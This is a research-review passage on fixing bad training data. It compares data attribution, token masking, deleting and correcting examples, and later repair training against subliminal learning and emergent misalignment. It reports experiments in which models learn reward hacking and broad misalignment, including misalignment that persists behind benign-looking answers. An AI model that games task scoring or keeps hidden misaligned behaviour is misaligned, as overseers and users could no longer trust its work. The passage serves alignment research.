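Attribution might be most useful when reading the examples reveals nothing, such as when a teacher model passes on a preference for an animal through lists of numbers. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small open models with three animals each. They scored the number lists with EK-FAC and two kinds of gradient similarity, then either deleted whole lists or masked single tokens, keeping them in the text but leaving them out of the loss.

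For comparison, they used divergence tokens, the points in a list where teachers that prefer different animals would write different numbers. Finding these tokens requires access to several such teachers, and a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for won't have that access.

Filtering tokens generally worked better than filtering whole lists. Divergence tokens make up about 10% of the data and are scattered across many lists. If they were spread evenly, deleting a tenth of the lists would remove only a tenth of the divergence tokens, while masking the right tenth of the tokens would remove them all. Averaging the token scores over a list also dilutes the few scores that matter.

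Of the three attribution methods, EK-FAC was the most consistent at ranking tokens, though it usually did worse than divergence tokens. In Qwen2.5-3B with a preference for dogs, training on the top-ranked 10% of tokens produced the same effect as training on all of them. The results for elephants were much weaker, and Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why. When EK-FAC ranked whole lists, its scores were no better than chance for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The two gradient similarity methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. A developer would therefore have to check the method by retraining each time, which requires already knowing which trait to test for.

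*TAME* (2026) applies token masking to emergent misalignment. Epifano says it greatly reduced misalignment from the same bad medical advice used in the experiments below. Masking keeps the sound parts of an example but doesn't supply a better answer.

### Correcting instead of deleting

Epifano's *Correct, Don't Delete* compares deleting and correcting the same bad examples. The training set is the half-medical mixture described earlier, with 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many UltraChat conversations. Epifano randomly selected 10%, 25% or 50% of the bad examples, then either deleted them or had Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite replace each bad answer with an accurate one of similar length and tone. Gemini was told to give real advice, not just suggest seeing a doctor. All other examples stayed the same, and every version of Qwen2.5-14B was trained for the same number of steps.

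The table shows the misalignment rate on the same 56 questions as before, averaged over three training runs. The rate was 28.5% with the mixture unchanged.

| Share of bad examples treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting 25% of the bad examples beat deleting 25% of them by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 13.2. At 50%, the difference was 12.3 points and much more certain. At 10%, the difference could have been due to chance. Deleting 25% of the bad examples may have helped slightly or not at all.

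Correction also led to better medical advice than deletion. On 200 held-out medical questions, a judge scored the corrected models' answers 12.9 points higher out of 100 than the deletion models' at the 25% dose, and 26.1 points higher at 50%. Epifano also gave multiple-choice medical exams to a selection of the models, but the pooled scores stayed within a point of the original model's, so a developer who relied on exams would not have noticed the bad advice.

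The likely reason is the one suggested for Gemini's date confusion, which went away when another teacher's responses replaced the original ones but not when the same prompts were dropped. After an example is deleted, the model's behaviour on that prompt depends on the remaining data, and here all the remaining medical answers are bad. Correcting a quarter of the medical answers makes that quarter good.

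The misalignment rate roughly tracked the share of medical answers that were still bad. Correcting 10%, 25% and 50% of the bad advice left 90%, 75% and 50% of the medical answers bad, and the misalignment rate fell to 87%, 68% and 49% of its starting value. After deletion, all the remaining medical answers were still bad, and the misalignment rate hardly moved. The match may be partly coincidence, since good examples on other subjects also reduced misalignment.

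### What in the corrections helps

Replacing a bad answer changes its wording as well as its advice and, unlike deletion, adds a good example. Epifano ran several controls to separate these effects.

| Change to the training set | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 10% of bad answers reworded, advice still bad | 29.6% |
| 10% replaced with the correct answers supplied with the dataset | 25.1% |
| 25% deleted, correct answers to new medical questions added | 23.1% |
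| 25% deleted, people's answers on unrelated subjects added | 26.3% |
| 25% deleted, the same unrelated questions answered by the rewriter | 21.8% |

Rewording the bad advice didn't help, so new wording alone probably doesn't explain correction's advantage over deletion. Adding correct answers to new medical questions gave about half of that advantage. These answers helped again in a second set of three runs, but it was less certain that correcting the answers to the original prompts was even better. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adding good medical examples, whether or not they answer the prompts that had bad ones.

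The last two rows complicate Epifano's conclusion that correct content is what matters. The unrelated questions came from Stack Exchange sites about subjects such as bicycles and pets, and the human-written answers were ones the askers had accepted. These should mostly be correct too, yet adding them did about as little as deletion alone. The rewriter's answers to the same questions lowered the rate by another 4.5 points, although the difference was not clear under one of the three judges. Perhaps they helped because they sounded like a conscientious assistant, which accepted forum answers may not. Telling the rewriter to be especially careful and honest made no measurable difference, but its ordinary answers may already have been careful and honest. None of the model-written answers on unrelated subjects improved the medical advice much.

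The choice of examples mattered somewhat. Epifano found that correcting the quarter of examples that a judge rated most harmful lowered the misalignment rate by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter. At the 10% dose, the misalignment rate was 22.3% when the judge chose the examples to correct and 25.1% when the choice came from the attribution method that had failed its test. The judge cost a few dollars, while attribution took about 12 hours on an expensive GPU.

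### Replications and limits

Correcting a quarter of the bad examples also beat deletion on a second model, Gemma 4 12B, by 5.1 points. With bad financial advice, the advantage was 14.9 points, though the interval was wide, from 3.4 to 26.4.

Epifano then tried demonstrations of reward hacking, in which the model exploits the way a task is scored. Training on them raised a hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Deleting a quarter of them did not change the score, while replacing that quarter with honest answers lowered it by 21.0 points, just short of the 21.3 points Epifano had set in advance as the threshold for success. The model never became broadly misaligned, so the result applies only to reward hacking.

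Epifano, an independent researcher working alone, ran each condition only three times, so several smaller differences remain unresolved. Epifano also knew in advance which examples were bad, whereas finding them in real training data would be much of the work. The experiments on medical and financial advice trained a very small adapter on one layer of the model, and full fine-tuning of a larger model might give a different result.

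Correction doesn't win in every experiment, either. Xiao and Aranguri compared deleting their top-ranked preference pairs with swapping the preferred and rejected responses:

| Pairs treated | Harmful responses after deletion | After swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 30,000 | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Deletion was better at the two smaller doses. Swapping 30,000 pairs also lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 72.5% to 68.2%. Swapping random pairs lowered it about as much, so the harm probably came from reversing preferences that had been right. A swap is a crude form of correction, because the rejected response was not written to be good, and preference training differs from SFT. But the results show that "correcting" examples that were already right can harm the model.

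### Repairing a model that has already learned the bad advice

Epifano also continued training the models that had been trained on the untouched mixture, for 107 steps, or one pass through 1,712 new examples. The models gave misaligned answers 2.4% of the time after training on the corrected medical answers, 2.5% after training on correct answers to other medical questions, and 14.9% after training on ordinary chat conversations. A developer who knows the subject of the bad examples may therefore not need to identify the examples themselves.

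These were the same 1,712 corrections that had lowered the rate only to 19.5% when mixed into the original training. In that run, the model also learned from the 5,137 remaining bad answers, whereas the later training contained nothing that contradicted the corrections.

Other researchers had already repaired misaligned models this way. *An Emergent Mirage* found that apparently rapid repairs largely disappeared when responses were matched for length, but Epifano's comparison used chat answers about as long as the corrections. The repair was still incomplete, since the repaired models' medical advice scored 10 to 13 points below the original model's 85.5.

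The repair may also be shallower than it looks. Epifano cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that later training on benign data can remove misalignment from answers to the standard questions, while prompts that resemble the bad training data still trigger it. Epifano didn't test for this or check whether the repair survives further training. Either problem could also affect the models trained on corrected mixtures.

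### When to delete and what correction requires

Deletion should be enough when the developer can find nearly all the bad examples and the remaining ones show the right behaviour, or when the model already behaves well without further training. The financial mixture met these conditions once the judge had removed 97% of the bad advice. Deletion should also work when the model can learn a behaviour only from the examples being deleted. Refusal in OLMo 3 seems to be such a case. Developers can look for others with fairly little compute by training a small model on an unrelated part of the data. If the small model still shows the behaviour, deleting examples of it probably won't help.

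Knowledge is often easier to remove from a model than behavior is, because a model can't readily infer a missing technical fact from its general character. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing information about weapons of mass destruction from pretraining data reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that models pretrained without data on dangerous biology remained noticeably worse at the subject even after training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

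Some examples have no good correction. If the request is invalid, or nobody on the team knows the answer, deleting the example is better than inventing a response.

Correcting an example requires knowing the right answer, and a plausible but wrong replacement may be harder to spot than the original. Epifano's rewriter had to be accurate in medicine, and its corrections still needed checking. On a strict test for bad advice, one judge failed 0.5% of the 1,712 corrections and another failed 7.9%. If the rewriter and the judge share a misconception, neither will catch the resulting error. The right answer also depends on the model being trained, because an accurate correction can still teach it to make claims that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

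The corrector may pass on its own traits to the model trained on its corrections. A developer who has one model rewrite thousands of answers should therefore test the trained model for the rewriting model's faults as well as for the original problem.

Correcting a trajectory takes more than rewriting a sentence. If a corrector changes which file an agent opens at step three, the tool results recorded after that no longer match the actions before them. The corrector then has to rerun the task from that step, or cut the trajectory there and train only on the part that is still valid.
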